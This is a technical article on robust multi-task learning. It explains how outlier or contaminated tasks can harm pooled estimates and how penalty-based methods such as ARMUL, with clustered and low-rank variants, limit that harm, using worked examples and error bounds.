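# Robust multi-task learning with outlier and contaminated tasks

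## Tasks, outlier tasks and what sharing can gain or lose

Multi-task learning is a branch of statistics and machine learning that fits several models at once, one per dataset, using information from each dataset to improve the other models. For example, several hospitals might each want a model for their own patients, or thirty people might each carry a phone that should recognise when its owner sits down. No single source has much data, so sharing helps when the sources are alike. But when some sources are unlike the rest, or somebody has tampered with their data, sharing can make a source's model worse than one fitted to its own data alone. Robust multi-task learning methods are designed to keep most of the gain from sharing while limiting the harm that a minority of bad sources can do.

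### Learning alone and learning from the pool

Much recent work on the problem uses the set-up in *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* (Duan and Wang, 2023). There are m tasks. Task j has n samples from its own probability distribution and a loss function that measures how badly a vector θ of d parameters fits a sample. The goal is to estimate the task's true parameter θ_j*, the vector with the smallest expected loss under that distribution. In linear regression, a sample is a pair (x, y) and the loss is the squared residual (y − xᵀθ)². In the simplest case, Gaussian mean estimation, a sample is a vector of d numbers whose entries each have unit variance, the loss is the squared distance between the sample and θ, and θ_j* is the mean.

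Single-task learning minimises the average loss over the task's own n samples. For a Gaussian mean, this gives the sample mean. Each of its d coordinates has variance 1/n, so the expected squared distance from the truth is d/n and the typical error is √(d/n). Data pooling merges all mn samples and fits one vector. If every task has the same mean, each coordinate has variance 1/(mn), and the error falls by a factor of √m to √(d/(mn)).

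If the means differ, the pooled average estimates θ̄, the average of the m means, which may be nobody's mean in particular. The expected squared error for task j is then

‖θ_j* − θ̄‖² + d/(mn),

against d/n for the same task alone. With many tasks the term d/(mn) is tiny, so pooling pays for task j roughly when its distance from the average is below √(d/n), the noise in its own estimate. Collecting more samples per task shrinks that noise and leaves the distance where it was. Pooling is therefore a remedy for small datasets, and it gets less attractive as n grows.

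The running example has m = 400 tasks, n = 100 samples per task and d = 100 parameters, with Gaussian samples of unit variance. Its figures leave out constants and logarithms. Single-task learning has an error of √(100/100) = 1.0. If all 400 means are equal, pooling has an error of √(100/40,000) = 0.05. Single-task learning would need 40,000 samples per task to match this. If each mean is 0.3 from the average, the pooled error is about 0.3, or about a third of the single-task error. At a distance of 1.0, pooling has no advantage.

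Pooling real tasks can increase error even when nobody has tampered with the data. Duan and Wang took smartphone recordings of 30 volunteers, treated each volunteer as a task, and fitted classifiers to tell sitting from five other activities. They had 225 to 328 training samples per volunteer and 101 variables. Over 100 runs, separate classifiers misclassified an average of 1.95% of the test samples, compared with 3.48% for a single pooled classifier.

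A minority of tasks can do the same damage even when all the others agree perfectly. If 40 of the 400 tasks have means displaced by 10 in one common direction and the other 360 share a mean, the pooled mean shifts by 0.1 × 10 = 1.0. Each of the 360 tasks then has a pooled error of about 1.0, the same as it would have alone, so a tenth of the tasks has cancelled the whole twentyfold gain. The displacement has no upper limit. If it is 100, the pooled error is 10, and a single task displaced by 400 does as much harm as the 40 tasks displaced by 10.

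The shift in the pooled mean depends on the direction of the displacements as well as their size. If the 40 displacements point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel, and the pooled mean shifts by only 10 × √40/400, about 0.16. An adversary would line them up, but they can also line up without one, for instance if the outlier tasks all come from one unusual population. Liu and Weng (2026) simulated such a case in *Robust Multi-Task Learning for Principal Component Analysis*. Principal component analysis finds the few directions in which data vary most. They kept 20 related tasks and added up to 25 outlier tasks grouped around a different set of directions. The error of the pooled estimate rose sharply as the number of outliers increased.

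### Kinds of bad task

An outlier task has true parameters far from those of the other tasks, though its data may be uncorrupted. A contaminated task's whole dataset may consist of arbitrary values, caused by a broken sensor or an adversary. A clean task is neither. The bad-task fraction, ε, is the fraction of tasks that are outliers or contaminated, and it is 0.1 in the running example.

No method can always tell an honest outlier task from a contaminated one. If an adversary draws 100 samples from a Gaussian with a displaced mean, the dataset is just what an honest outlier would have produced. An honest outlier's samples carry information about its true parameter, so an error of √(d/n) is achievable, but a contaminated task's samples may carry none, and then no error guarantee is possible for that task. Tian, Gu and Feng (2023), in *Learning from Similar Linear Representations*, therefore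 seek good estimates for the clean tasks whatever the other datasets contain, and for the remaining tasks too if those happen to follow the same linear model.

Papers also differ in how much power they give the adversary. *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity* (Tian, Li and Avella Medina, 2026) allows the adversary to choose up to εm tasks, with ε below one half, and rewrite their data in a way that may depend on the clean data. For their lower bounds, Liu and Weng use a model in which the bad data can have any distribution but must be independent of the clean data. The first adversary is stronger because it can tailor the bad data to the random errors in the clean tasks.

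In both formulations, the data are contaminated before fitting starts. In federated learning, contamination can also enter during fitting. Participants keep their data and exchange model updates over many rounds, and a malicious participant can send false messages and change them from round to round. Researchers call this a Byzantine attack.

Much of classical robust statistics deals with bad samples scattered within one dataset rather than with bad tasks. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (2025) gives the usual definition, in which an adversary looks at the n samples and changes at most a fraction α of them. The two kinds of contamination have different effects even when the total number of bad samples is the same. Corrupting ten samples in each of the 400 datasets gives 4,000 bad samples, and so does corrupting forty datasets entirely.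 Scattered corruption leaves no task with clean data, whereas corrupting forty datasets leaves 360 tasks with untouched data, and each of these can get an error of 1.0 by using only its own data. *Federated Differential Privacy with Batch Contamination* (2026) cites work on mean estimation that allows both kinds at once, with some batches wholly corrupt and some corrupted samples in the good batches.

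The problem does not include adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters slightly at test time so that a trained model gets them wrong. Such an attack can succeed even when the training data are sound and the estimate of θ_j* is excellent. In a paper on multi-task learning, however, "adversarial robustness" may well refer to corrupted training sets.

### Measuring how related the tasks are

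Duan and Wang describe a collection of tasks with two numbers. They call m tasks (ε, δ)-related if there is a set S containing at least (1 − ε)m of the tasks, and a centre θ, such that

‖θ_j* − θ‖ ≤ δ for every task j in S.

The tasks outside S can have any parameters. The heterogeneity δ is the largest distance from a clean task to the common centre. When ε = δ = 0, all tasks share the same parameters. Duan and Wang also allow the data outside S to be arbitrarily contaminated, as long as one then considers only the tasks in S. *Multi-task Linear Regression without Eigenvalue Lower Bounds* (Kim, 2026) uses the same definition for regression.

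Every collection of tasks satisfies the definition, because any collection is (0, δ)-related once δ is large enough. A collection can also have more than one valid pair. The running example with 40 tasks displaced by 10 is (0.1, 0)-related, with the 40 as the exceptions. It is also (0, 5)-related, with no exceptions and the centre halfway between the two groups. An error bound that holds for every valid pair holds for the most favourable one, which here is clearly (0.1, 0). The pair (0, 5) gives no reason to share, because a δ of 5 is five times the error of working alone.

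Because δ is a maximum, a single clean task at the edge of the group can determine its value for every task. Tian, Li and Avella Medina describe the group more finely, with a bound on the average squared distance from the centre and a separate bound for each task.

Both ε and δ are hard to determine from the data. In the running example, the sample means of two tasks with identical true means lie about √2 ≈ 1.41 apart because of noise alone. A true gap of 0.3 raises this distance to about 1.45, an increase smaller than the variation from pair to pair. Yet a gap of 0.3 matters, since it is six times the ideal pooled error. Duan and Wang conclude that one can prove a method does well whenever the tasks are close, and still be unable to compute from a given collection of datasets how well it has done.

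### Two ways to score the result

The clean-task error is the largest distance between estimate and truth over the clean tasks, max ‖θ̂_j − θ_j*‖ for j in S. A participant with sound data can use it to judge how bad joining the others could be. Somebody responsible for the whole collection would use the mean squared error over all tasks, including the outlier tasks, which is (1/m) Σ ‖θ̂_j − θ_j*‖².

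The two can lead to opposite conclusions about the same estimates. The table gives both for the running example, where the displaced tasks are honest outliers. Its last row is an ideal that pools the 360 other tasks and fits the 40 displaced ones separately. This requires being told which tasks are displaced, which no real method is.

| Method and situation | Clean-task error | Mean squared error, all tasks |
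|---|---|---|
| Single-task learning, any situation | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Pooling, all 400 means agree | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Pooling, 40 means displaced by 10 in one direction | 1.0 | 9 |
| Pooling, 40 means displaced by 10 in unrelated directions | 0.17 | 10 |
| Pooling the 360, fitting the 40 alone | 0.053 | 0.10 |

When the outliers are displaced in unrelated directions, pooling is six times better than single-task learning for the clean tasks but ten times worse in mean squared error over all tasks, because each displaced task receives an estimate about 10 away from its own mean. Even in the ideal row, nearly all of the 0.10 comes from the 40 outliers, which have no similar tasks to borrow from. Their contribution, εd/n, is also part of the proved lower bound for the mean squared error, and it can hide differences between methods that matter a great deal for the clean tasks.

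Tian, Li and Avella Medina do not find the mean squared error "particularly meaningful", for the related reason that it includes the contaminated tasks. They are surely right about contaminated tasks, where the data carry no information about the parameter, so it is odd to average in the estimation error. The objection is weaker for outlier tasks that are not contaminated, since a volunteer with an unusual gait still wants a phone that works. Liu and Weng report both measures, under different assumptions. They allow the outlier tasks any distribution when they bound the error on the worst clean task, but require well-behaved tails and a true covariance matrix when they bound the average error.

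A low average error can also hide a large error on a single task. The classic example is the James–Stein estimator, which moves many separate sample means towards a common point by a factor computed from the data. Duan and Wang recount that, for more than a few one-dimensional means, its expected total squared error is always below that of the separate sample means. If 400 true means are equal and each sample mean has unit variance, the expected total falls from 400 to 3. But this guarantee covers only the total, and a task far from most of the others can have a much larger error than if it had been estimated alone.

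Liu and Weng found the same thing in the smartphone recordings. Using only the data on standing and lying down, they estimated 15 principal directions for each of the 30 volunteers and measured the share of variation in held-out data that those directions capture. Pooling raised the average share from 0.677 to 0.683 but lowered it for the worst-off volunteer from 0.592 to 0.535.

Another way to measure error is to compare predictions rather than parameters. In regression, if the covariates hardly vary in some direction, the data cannot determine θ precisely in that direction, and the Euclidean distance between parameters can stay large even when all tasks are identical and clean. Predictions barely depend on that part of θ, so Kim measures the average squared difference between the predictions made with θ̂_j and those made with θ_j*.

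### Minimax rates, safety and adaptivity

Theorists compare methods by their worst-case error, which for fixed ε and δ is the largest error over all arrangements of tasks and contamination. The minimax rate is the smallest worst-case error that any method can achieve, up to constants. For a single Gaussian task on its own, this rate is √(d/n), so in the running example no method can reliably beat an error of order 1.0 with 100 samples and no outside data.

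A safety guarantee is a proof that a joint method is never worse than single-task learning by more than a constant or logarithmic factor, however unrelated the tasks are. Duan and Wang call this a "safe net", and Tian, Gu and Feng call it a "safe-net guarantee". Such a guarantee makes sense for a clean task even when others are contaminated, because the method can fall back on the clean task's own data. The logarithm usually enters because the proof covers the worst of m tasks at once, and the worst of many errors is larger than a typical one. This also happens in single-task learning. Among 400 one-dimensional sample means from 100 samples each, the typical error is 0.1 and the largest is about 0.3. In 100 dimensions the ratio is smaller, with a typical error of roughly 1.0 and a largest error of roughly 1.2. The constants are more of a concern, since a method that is "safe" in this sense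 could still double a participant's error.

An adaptive method reaches the right rate without needing δ as an input, or ε when there are bad tasks. If there are no bad tasks and δ is known, one can pool when δ is below about √(d/n) and learn each task separately otherwise, for a squared error of about min{d/(mn) + δ², d/n}. Kim distinguishes adaptivity from safety and from robustness, which is accuracy in the presence of an unknown fraction of outliers. The distinction is useful because single-task learning is safe and unaffected by contamination in other tasks, but never gains from related tasks.

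With bad tasks present, choosing between the baselines is no longer enough, even for someone who knows ε and δ exactly. When 40 tasks are displaced by 10 in the same direction, pooling all 400 tasks and learning each task separately both give a clean-task error of 1.0. The other 360 tasks agree perfectly, and pooling only those would give an error of 0.053.

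## Pulling each task towards a shared centre

With 40 of the 400 tasks displaced in one direction, a good method would pool the other 360 and leave the 40 near their own data, without knowing in advance which tasks are which. Duan and Wang designed ARMUL, short for Adaptive and Robust Multi-task Learning, to do roughly this by solving one optimisation problem. Each task keeps its own estimate θ_j, all the tasks share a centre β, and the method picks the m estimates and the centre together to minimise

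Σ_j [ f_j(θ_j) + λ‖θ_j − β‖ ],

where f_j is the average loss over the task's n samples and λ is a number that the user sets. The first term measures how badly θ_j fits the task's own data. The second is the shared-centre penalty, a charge for placing θ_j away from β. If λ is zero, distance costs nothing and the result is single-task learning. If λ is very large, every θ_j equals β and the result is data pooling.

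The penalty uses the distance, whereas many older methods use the squared distance. Both the resistance to bad tasks and the safety guarantee depend on this choice. The reason is easiest to see when each task has a single number to estimate.

### One-dimensional means

When each task is to estimate a one-dimensional Gaussian mean and the loss is half the squared distance, f_j(θ) equals ½(θ − x̄_j)² plus a constant, where x̄_j is the sample mean of task j. The data therefore affect the estimate only through x̄_j.

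Hold the centre β fixed and suppose that x̄_j lies above it. Moving θ_j up from β towards x̄_j lowers the loss at the rate x̄_j − θ_j and raises the penalty at the rate λ. The move pays only while x̄_j − θ_j is larger than λ. If x̄_j is within λ of the centre, the move never pays, and the estimate is exactly β. If x̄_j is further away, the estimate climbs until it is λ short of x̄_j and stops there. The same argument works below the centre, so

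θ̂_j = β if |x̄_j − β| ≤ λ, and otherwise θ̂_j is x̄_j moved by λ towards β.

Statisticians call this operation soft thresholding and commonly use it to set small coefficients to zero. Here it sets small differences from the centre to zero.

To find the centre, substitute these estimates back into the objective. A task whose sample mean is at a distance r from β then costs

r²/2 if r ≤ λ, and λr − λ²/2 if r > λ.

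In the second case the loss contributes λ²/2 and the penalty contributes λ(r − λ). The sum of the loss and the penalty, as a function of r, is the Huber loss, which Peter Huber introduced in 1964 for estimating the middle of a dataset with outliers. It grows quadratically up to r = λ and linearly beyond that. The centre minimises the total Huber loss over the m sample means, so it is a Huber estimate with whole tasks as the data points. At the minimum, the tasks' pulls on the centre cancel out. A task within λ of the centre pulls with a force equal to its distance, and a task further away pulls with a force of λ, however far away it is.

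Suppose five tasks have sample means of 1.00, 1.05, 0.95, 1.02 and 5.00, and λ is 0.3. The fifth task pulls the centre β upwards with a force of 0.3. The other four sample means add up to 4.02, so those tasks pull it downwards with a total force of 4β − 4.02. The forces balance at β = 4.32/4 = 1.08. The first four sample means are all within 0.3 of this centre, so the estimate for each of those tasks is 1.08. The estimate for the fifth is 5.00 − 0.3 = 4.70. The pooled mean is 1.80, which is far from every task. If the fifth sample mean were 500 instead of 5.00, the pooled mean would rise to 100.8, but the ARMUL centre would stay at 1.08 and the estimate for the fifth task would be 499.7.

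The result depends on λ, as the same five tasks show:

| λ | Centre | Estimates for tasks 1 to 4 | Estimate for task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.02 | 1.02, 1.03, 0.97, 1.02 | 4.98 |
| 0.3 | 1.08 | 1.08 each | 4.70 |
| 1.5 | 1.38 | 1.38 each | 3.50 |
| 4 | 1.80 | 1.80 each | 1.80 |

When λ is tiny, the centre is close to the median of the sample means and the tasks share almost no information. Once λ passes 3.2, the method is identical to pooling. The useful values are just large enough to merge the four similar tasks, because any further increase only gives the fifth task more influence. Duan and Wang suggest reading the procedure as a hypothesis test followed by an estimate. The test checks whether the tasks differ by more than noise would explain, and λ sets its strictness.

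### Squared penalties and James–Stein shrinkage

A squared penalty, also known as a ridge penalty, looks like a small change. Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of slides on transfer learning, list the ridge penalty and an "adaptive ℓ2-penalty" next to each other under the heading of biased regularisation. The behaviour is quite different, though. If one minimises Σ_j [(θ_j − x̄_j)² + λ(θ_j − β)²], the centre is the ordinary mean of the sample means, and every estimate moves the same fraction of the way towards it:

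θ̂_j = β + (x̄_j − β)/(1 + λ).

With λ = 1, each of the five estimates lies halfway between the task's sample mean and 1.80. The first four are about 1.40, 1.43, 1.38 and 1.41, and the fifth is 3.40. The estimates for the four similar tasks do not merge, and all four are less accurate than if each task had used only its own data. If the fifth sample mean were 500, the first four estimates would be about 51.

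Duan and Wang show that the James–Stein estimator is the squared-penalty estimator with a particular λ computed from the spread of the sample means. When each sample mean has unit variance, James–Stein multiplies each task's distance from the pooled mean by 1 − (m − 3)/S, where S is the sum of the squared distances. A common refinement, the positive-part version, replaces a negative factor with zero.

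The factor adapts to how similar the tasks are, but one outlier can remove nearly all the shrinkage. Suppose the five sample means above each come from 100 samples with unit noise, so each has a standard error of 0.1. For the first four tasks alone, S is 0.53 in units of the noise variance. The factor is negative, so the positive-part version pools the tasks completely and estimates each mean as 1.005. Adding the fifth task raises S to about 1,277 and the factor to 0.998, so each task is learned almost alone, even though the first four agree as well as before. Duan and Wang note more generally that tasks far from the rest reduce the overall gain from James–Stein shrinkage.

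ARMUL never moves a one-dimensional estimate more than λ from the task's own sample mean. Efron and Morris proposed a similar cap for James–Stein shrinkage in 1972, calling the results limited translation estimators. The cap makes the guarantee looser. James–Stein's guarantee on the total squared error holds without any extra constant factor, whereas ARMUL's holds only up to a constant and, in the worst case, a logarithmic factor. But ARMUL's guarantee covers each task separately, and it extends to regression and classification.

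### Several dimensions and the choice of λ

For Gaussian means in d dimensions, the same calculation gives

θ̂_j = β + (1 − λ/‖x̄_j − β‖)₊ (x̄_j − β),

where the subscript + means that a negative number becomes zero. A task within λ of the centre takes the centre as its estimate. Any other task moves a distance λ straight towards it.

In the running example, the noise in a task's sample mean has a length of about 1.0, and about 1.2 in the worst of the 400 tasks. With λ = 0.5, practically every clean task would be further than λ from even a perfect centre. None would merge, and each would still have an error of about 0.5. With λ = 1.5, all 360 clean tasks merge. The 40 displaced tasks each pull with a force of 1.5, which moves the centre by 40 × 1.5/360, or about 0.17. The clean tasks then have an error of about 0.17, compared with 1.0 for both pooling and single-task learning, and 0.053 when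 the 40 displaced tasks are known and left out. The size of the displacement hardly matters once it is well above λ.

So λ should be a little larger than the noise in the worst task. Duan and Wang recommend a constant times √((d + log m)/n), where d accounts for the typical length of the noise and log m accounts for taking the largest of m draws. In the running example, the formula gives 1.03 before multiplying by the constant, and the logarithm hardly matters. In one dimension, with the same m and n, the logarithm matters more, and the formula gives 0.26 compared with a typical error of 0.1.

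The method is adaptive because this formula does not depend on ε or δ. The formula works because it sets λ at the scale of a single task's noise. If a task differs from the centre by less than this, the difference is hard to detect in its data, so merging risks little extra error compared with working alone. If the difference is larger, the task keeps its own estimate, shifted by λ, which is again about the size of its noise. The user needs to know the noise level but can estimate it from each task's data.

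Duan and Wang choose the constant by five-fold cross-validation. They fit on four fifths of every dataset, measure prediction error on the remaining fifth, and keep the constant with the lowest error averaged over tasks. In their simulations they searched values from 0.2 to 2. All tasks share one constant, so the search is one-dimensional even with 400 tasks.

If the sample sizes differ, task j gets a weight of n_j in the objective and a penalty level proportional to √(d/n_j), so its maximum pull on the centre is proportional to √n_j. A contaminated task with 10,000 samples can pull as hard as ten contaminated tasks with 100 each. The effect is milder than in pooling, where the task would count as a hundred, but an adversary can still gain influence by sending a larger dataset.

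### Computing the estimates

For the single-centre version, the objective is convex in all its variables whenever the losses are convex, so it has no false minima. It is not differentiable where θ_j = β, which is where many of the estimates end up. The algorithm therefore works with the differences v_j = θ_j − β and repeats three steps:

1. For each task, take a gradient step on its loss with step size η, which gives u_j = v_j − η∇f_j(β + v_j).
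2. Shorten the result by ηλ, or set it to zero if it is shorter than that: v_j = (1 − ηλ/‖u_j‖)₊ u_j.
3. Hold the differences fixed and take a gradient step for β on the total loss Σ_j f_j(β + v_j).

The first two steps form a proximal gradient step, the standard way to handle a penalty with a corner. These two steps can run separately for each task, and only the third step combines the tasks. Duan and Wang found that one proximal step per round was enough in practice.

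On the five one-dimensional tasks, with λ = 0.3 and a step size of one, the first two steps reproduce the soft-thresholding formula exactly. If the third step sets the centre to its best value given the current differences, each round moves the centre by the average of the five capped pulls. The centre starts at the pooled mean of 1.80 and moves to 1.62, 1.44, 1.26, 1.12, 1.09 and then 1.08. In each of the first three rounds, the four similar tasks pull down and the fifth pulls up, all with the maximum force of 0.3, so the centre falls by (4 × 0.3 − 0.3)/5 = 0.18.

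### Staying close to a task's own data

The safety guarantee comes from what Duan and Wang call personalisation. Let θ̃_j be the single-task estimate, the minimiser of f_j alone. Suppose that f_j has curvature of at least ρ around this point, so that at a distance s from θ̃_j its slope is at least ρs. The ARMUL estimate minimises f_j plus the penalty. At the minimum the slope of the loss balances the slope of the penalty, and the slope of an unsquared distance times λ never exceeds λ. Hence ρs ≤ λ, or

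‖θ̂_j − θ̃_j‖ ≤ λ/ρ.

Because this argument does not depend on the location of the centre, the bound holds even if an adversary fully controls β, provided that the task's own data are sound. A squared penalty gives no such bound, since its slope grows with the distance to the centre and a remote centre can pull an estimate arbitrarily far.

When ρ measures the curvature of the expected loss, the bound becomes 2λ/ρ, because the curvature in a finite sample can be somewhat lower. With the recommended λ, the distance between the two estimates has the same order as the single-task error. Every task with sound data, outlier or not, therefore has an error of order √((d + log m)/n), the same rate that single-task learning achieves on the worst of m tasks.

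"The same order" can still mean a noticeable loss. In the running example with λ = 1.5, each of the 40 displaced tasks gets an estimate 1.5 from its own sample mean, towards the centre. The noise in that sample mean has a length of about 1.0 and points in a mostly unrelated direction, so the total error is about √(1.0² + 1.5²) = 1.8. If these tasks are honest outliers, joining the others has nearly doubled their error. That is within the guarantee, but a participant who suspects their task is unusual may reasonably prefer to stay out.

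### The error bound

For the clean tasks, Duan and Wang prove something better than safety. If the tasks are (ε, δ)-related and λ is at least a constant times √((d + log m)/n), then with high probability

clean-task error ≤ C [ √(d/(mn)) + min(δ, λ) + ελ ],

and the error for honest outlier tasks is at most Cλ. Here C is a constant and the noise level is one. The first bound also holds when the data outside the clean set are arbitrary.

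The first term is the error from pooling m identical tasks. The second is the error added by differences among the clean tasks, which stops growing once those differences exceed λ. The third is the error added by the bad tasks.

When every task is clean and they all share the same parameter, the slope of each task's loss at that parameter is only noise, and λ is larger than that noise. So when the centre β is near the true parameter, moving a task's estimate away from β raises the penalty more than it lowers the loss. The estimates therefore stay at β, and the objective for β is the ordinary pooled loss, whose minimiser has an error of √(d/(mn)).

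Next add εm bad tasks. Whatever data they hold, each one's contribution to the objective for β is a convex function with a slope of at most λ. Together they can push with a force of at most εmλ. The clean tasks resist with a total curvature of at least ρ(1 − ε)m, so the centre moves by at most

ελ / (ρ(1 − ε)).

The five-task example attains this bound exactly. One bad task pushes with a force of 0.3 against four clean tasks with unit curvature, so the centre moves by 0.3/4 = 0.075, from 1.005 to 1.08. The argument works for any bad data that give a convex loss, so for a fixed set of bad tasks, the bound holds even if an adversary sees the clean data before choosing the bad data.

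Finally, suppose the clean tasks differ by up to δ. If δ is small compared with λ, the clean tasks still merge at the centre, and each has an extra error of order δ. If δ is larger, the merging argument no longer applies, but the personalisation bound still limits the error to order λ. Together, these two cases give the term min(δ, λ).

For the running example, with λ = 1.0 and constants dropped, the bound gives these clean-task errors:

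| Bad tasks | δ = 0 | δ = 0.3 | δ = 1 | δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.35 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 1 of 400 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 40 of 400 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 1.15 | 1.15 |

Single-task learning has an error of 1.0, and the slight excess over this in the last two columns is within the constants omitted from the table. A single bad task adds 1.0/400 = 0.0025, too little to show in the table, whereas under pooling a single task displaced by 400 cancelled the whole gain. In general, the third term is smaller than the first when there are fewer than about √m bad tasks, which is 20 in this example. Differences among the clean tasks are a more serious limit. A δ of 0.3 already removes most of the twentyfold gain, and the method does not reduce this loss because the tasks still merge completely. Duan and Wang prove that with no bad tasks and δ below a constant times √((d + log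 m)/n), ARMUL returns exactly the pooled estimate.

They also bound the mean squared error over all tasks by d/(mn) + min(δ², d/n) + εd/n, up to logarithms, which matches the minimax lower bound. They leave open whether the remaining logarithm is unavoidable when ε and δ are unknown. For the clean tasks alone, the term ελ is too large by a factor of up to √d in high dimension.

The theorem's constants also make it a poor guide to choosing λ, although it is a good guide to how the error scales. The version for fixed data requires λ to exceed 5κ/(1 − κε′) times the largest noise in a clean task, where ε′ is the ratio of bad to clean tasks and κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature. For Gaussian means κ is 1, and with 40 bad tasks and 360 clean ones the multiple is about 5.6. In the running example λ would have to be about 6.8, and the 40 displaced tasks would shift the centre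 by 0.75 instead of 0.17. Those tasks' own errors would be close to 7. The direct calculation above shows that λ = 1.5 works much better here.

### What the theorem assumes

The losses must be convex and twice differentiable, and within some fixed radius of each clean task's true parameter, the curvature of the expected loss must lie between two positive constants. This local strong convexity holds automatically for Gaussian means. In linear regression, it means the covariates vary by a comparable amount in every direction. Kim objects that real datasets often contain uneven measurements, with some patterns much easier to observe than others, and that existing theory for robust multi-task learning often rules this out. The objection applies with some force here, because both main steps of the proof depend on the smallest curvature, ρ. If the covariates barely vary in some direction, ρ is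 close to zero and the personalisation bound λ/ρ lets an estimate drift far.

Clean data must also have light tails, meaning that very large values are about as rare as in a Gaussian distribution. Linear regression meets this condition if the covariates have such tails and the residuals are bounded. Unbounded residuals with light tails add only logarithmic factors. ARMUL protects tasks from one another, but each f_j is a plain average over the task's samples, so a few extreme samples in an otherwise good dataset can spoil that task's estimate, as in single-task learning.

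For general losses, each task needs more than a constant times d log n log m samples. With 100 parameters and 400 tasks, that comes to about 5,100 samples per task even if the constant is 1. The proof uses this condition to ensure that the curvature of each task's sample loss is close to its expected value. The loss for estimating a Gaussian mean has a known curvature, so the running example does not need the condition and can use n = 100. A regression with 100 samples and 100 parameters would fall outside the theorem. The method appeals mainly for tasks with few data, but the general guarantee applies only when each task has enough data for single-task learning to be fairly accurate already.

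The last condition is that ε is below a constant. In the version for fixed data, the number of bad tasks divided by the number of clean ones must be less than 1/κ. For Gaussian means, this only requires most tasks to be clean. If κ is 10, at most 36 of 400 tasks can be bad, so the 40 in the running example would be too many. Above the limit, the personalisation bound still holds for each clean task, but sharing is no longer proven to help.

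When sample sizes are unequal, the recommended λ grows with a measure of imbalance whose square is at most the largest clean sample size divided by the average. If one clean task has 10,000 samples and 399 have 100 each, this measure is about 8, which loosens the bound for all the small tasks.

### Several centres or a shared subspace

A single centre does not help if the tasks form two equal groups a long way apart. Duan and Wang therefore state ARMUL in a more general form. Each task gets its own reference point γ_j, the penalty becomes λ‖θ_j − γ_j‖, and the reference points must together follow a pattern the user specifies. Requiring them all to be equal gives the single-centre version, called vanilla ARMUL. The clustered version allows K centres and assigns each task to one of them. In the low-rank version, the reference points lie in a shared r-dimensional subspace. The personalisation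 argument does not depend on where the reference points are, so it holds for every pattern, including a badly wrong one.

The clustered version alternates between updating the centres and assigning each task to the centre that fits it best. With no bad tasks, its error for every task is at most of order

√(Kd/(mn)) + min(Kδ, λ),

where δ is now the largest distance from a task to the centre of its own cluster, and λ is of order K√((d + log m)/n). The first term is what one would get by pooling the m/K tasks in each cluster with the correct labels, and for small δ the method recovers all the labels. The theorem requires the centres to be well separated and no cluster to be much smaller than the rest. The larger λ also weakens the safety guarantee, which allows an error K times that of single-task learning.

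Some outlier tasks stop being outliers under this description. The 40 tasks displaced by 10 in one direction all share a mean, so with K = 2 they form their own cluster. If the method finds the clusters, the other 360 tasks have an error of 0.053 and the 40 have an error of √(100/4,000) = 0.16, compared with 1.8 under the single-centre version. The theorem does not guarantee this for the running example, because its explicit constants would require the two centres to be more than 100 apart.

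Tasks that fit no cluster cause more trouble with several centres than with one. A small group of outliers can take up one centre, which forces two real clusters to share another. To prevent this, Duan and Wang analyse a variant that requires a minimum number of tasks in every estimated cluster. They prove an error bound with an added term ελ, as in the single-centre case, but only for ε below a constant times 1/K². For two equal clusters of Gaussian tasks, the explicit constant allows 14 bad tasks out of 400. At K = 10 the limit is 25 times lower, so it would allow no bad tasks out of 400.

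The low-rank version suits tasks that differ from one another in only a few ways. If each clean parameter is within δ of an r-dimensional subspace, and r is a small constant, the error is of order

√(d/(mn)) + √(1/n) + δ,

up to logarithms, and never more than the order of √(d/n). The tasks learn the subspace jointly from all mn samples, which gives the first term. Each task must then estimate its own r coordinates within the subspace from n samples, which gives the second. In the running example the sum is 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15 when δ is zero, even though the 400 parameters may be far apart. The coordinates must be bounded and spread over all r directions, since no method can learn a direction that hardly any task uses.

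This theorem assumes that there are no outlier or contaminated tasks. Duan and Wang leave the case of ε > 0 to future work. For now, the only guarantee for a clean task in a low-rank fit with contaminated tasks is the personalisation bound, which ensures that the task will not do much worse than if it were fitted alone, but not that it will do better.

| Version | Reference points | Proved with no bad tasks | Proved with bad tasks |
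|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | One centre | Pooling rate plus min(δ, λ) | Added term ελ, for ε below a constant |
| Clustered | K centres | Pooling rate within clusters plus min(Kδ, λ) | Added term ελ, with a minimum cluster size and ε below order 1/K² |
| Low-rank | Subspace of r dimensions | √(d/(mn)) + √(1/n) + δ, up to a cap | Safety only |

The clustered and low-rank theorems also describe the exact minimisers of their objectives. These objectives are not jointly convex, so alternating updates may stop at a worse solution. The single-centre version does not have this problem.

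### Estimating the bound from data

A user of ARMUL cannot get a numerical error estimate by inserting ε and δ into the bound. One of the two reasons Duan and Wang give is that the same tasks have many valid pairs of ε and δ. The method benefits from the best pair without anyone having to find it, but calculating the estimate would require finding it.

The other reason applies even if ε is known to be zero. With n samples per task and one parameter, the data determine δ only to within about 1/√n. For n = 100 that is 0.1, so the δ² in the bound for the mean squared error is uncertain by up to 0.01. This is also the mean squared error of single-task learning, and therefore the largest value the bound can take, up to a logarithm. The smallest value, for 400 identical tasks, is 1/40,000 = 0.000025. The uncertainty covers the entire range, so we cannot tell from the estimated bound whether there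 is a 400-fold gain or none.

A user can hold out part of every dataset and compare the prediction errors of ARMUL and single-task learning, averaged over all the tasks. With 400 independent tasks, that average is about 20 times less noisy than a comparison on one task, so it may well show which method is better overall. An individual hospital or phone owner has only its own held-out samples, so its comparison is much noisier.

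## Robust sharing for correlated covariates, sparse differences and mixtures

Real tasks often violate the conditions for ARMUL's guarantee. Covariates can be strongly correlated, two hospitals may need the same model except for a few very different coefficients, and fitting clusters to unlabelled data is not a convex problem.

### Regression with uneven covariates

The second-moment matrix of task j, Σ_j = (1/n) Σ_i x_ji x_jiᵀ, describes how much its covariates vary. For a unit vector v, vᵀΣ_j v is the average squared size of the covariates in the direction v. The smallest eigenvalue, ρ, is the smallest such value over all directions. Correlated covariates make ρ small because some combination of them hardly varies. According to Kim, the existing analysis of ARMUL gives a clean task a squared parameter error of order

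(1/ρ²) [ d/(mn) + min(δ²/ρ², d/n) + ε²d/n ],

when the largest eigenvalue is at most one. If the covariates are uniform on a sphere of radius one, each has a mean square of 1/d. Then ρ is about 1/d, and with d = 100 the factor 1/ρ² is 10,000.

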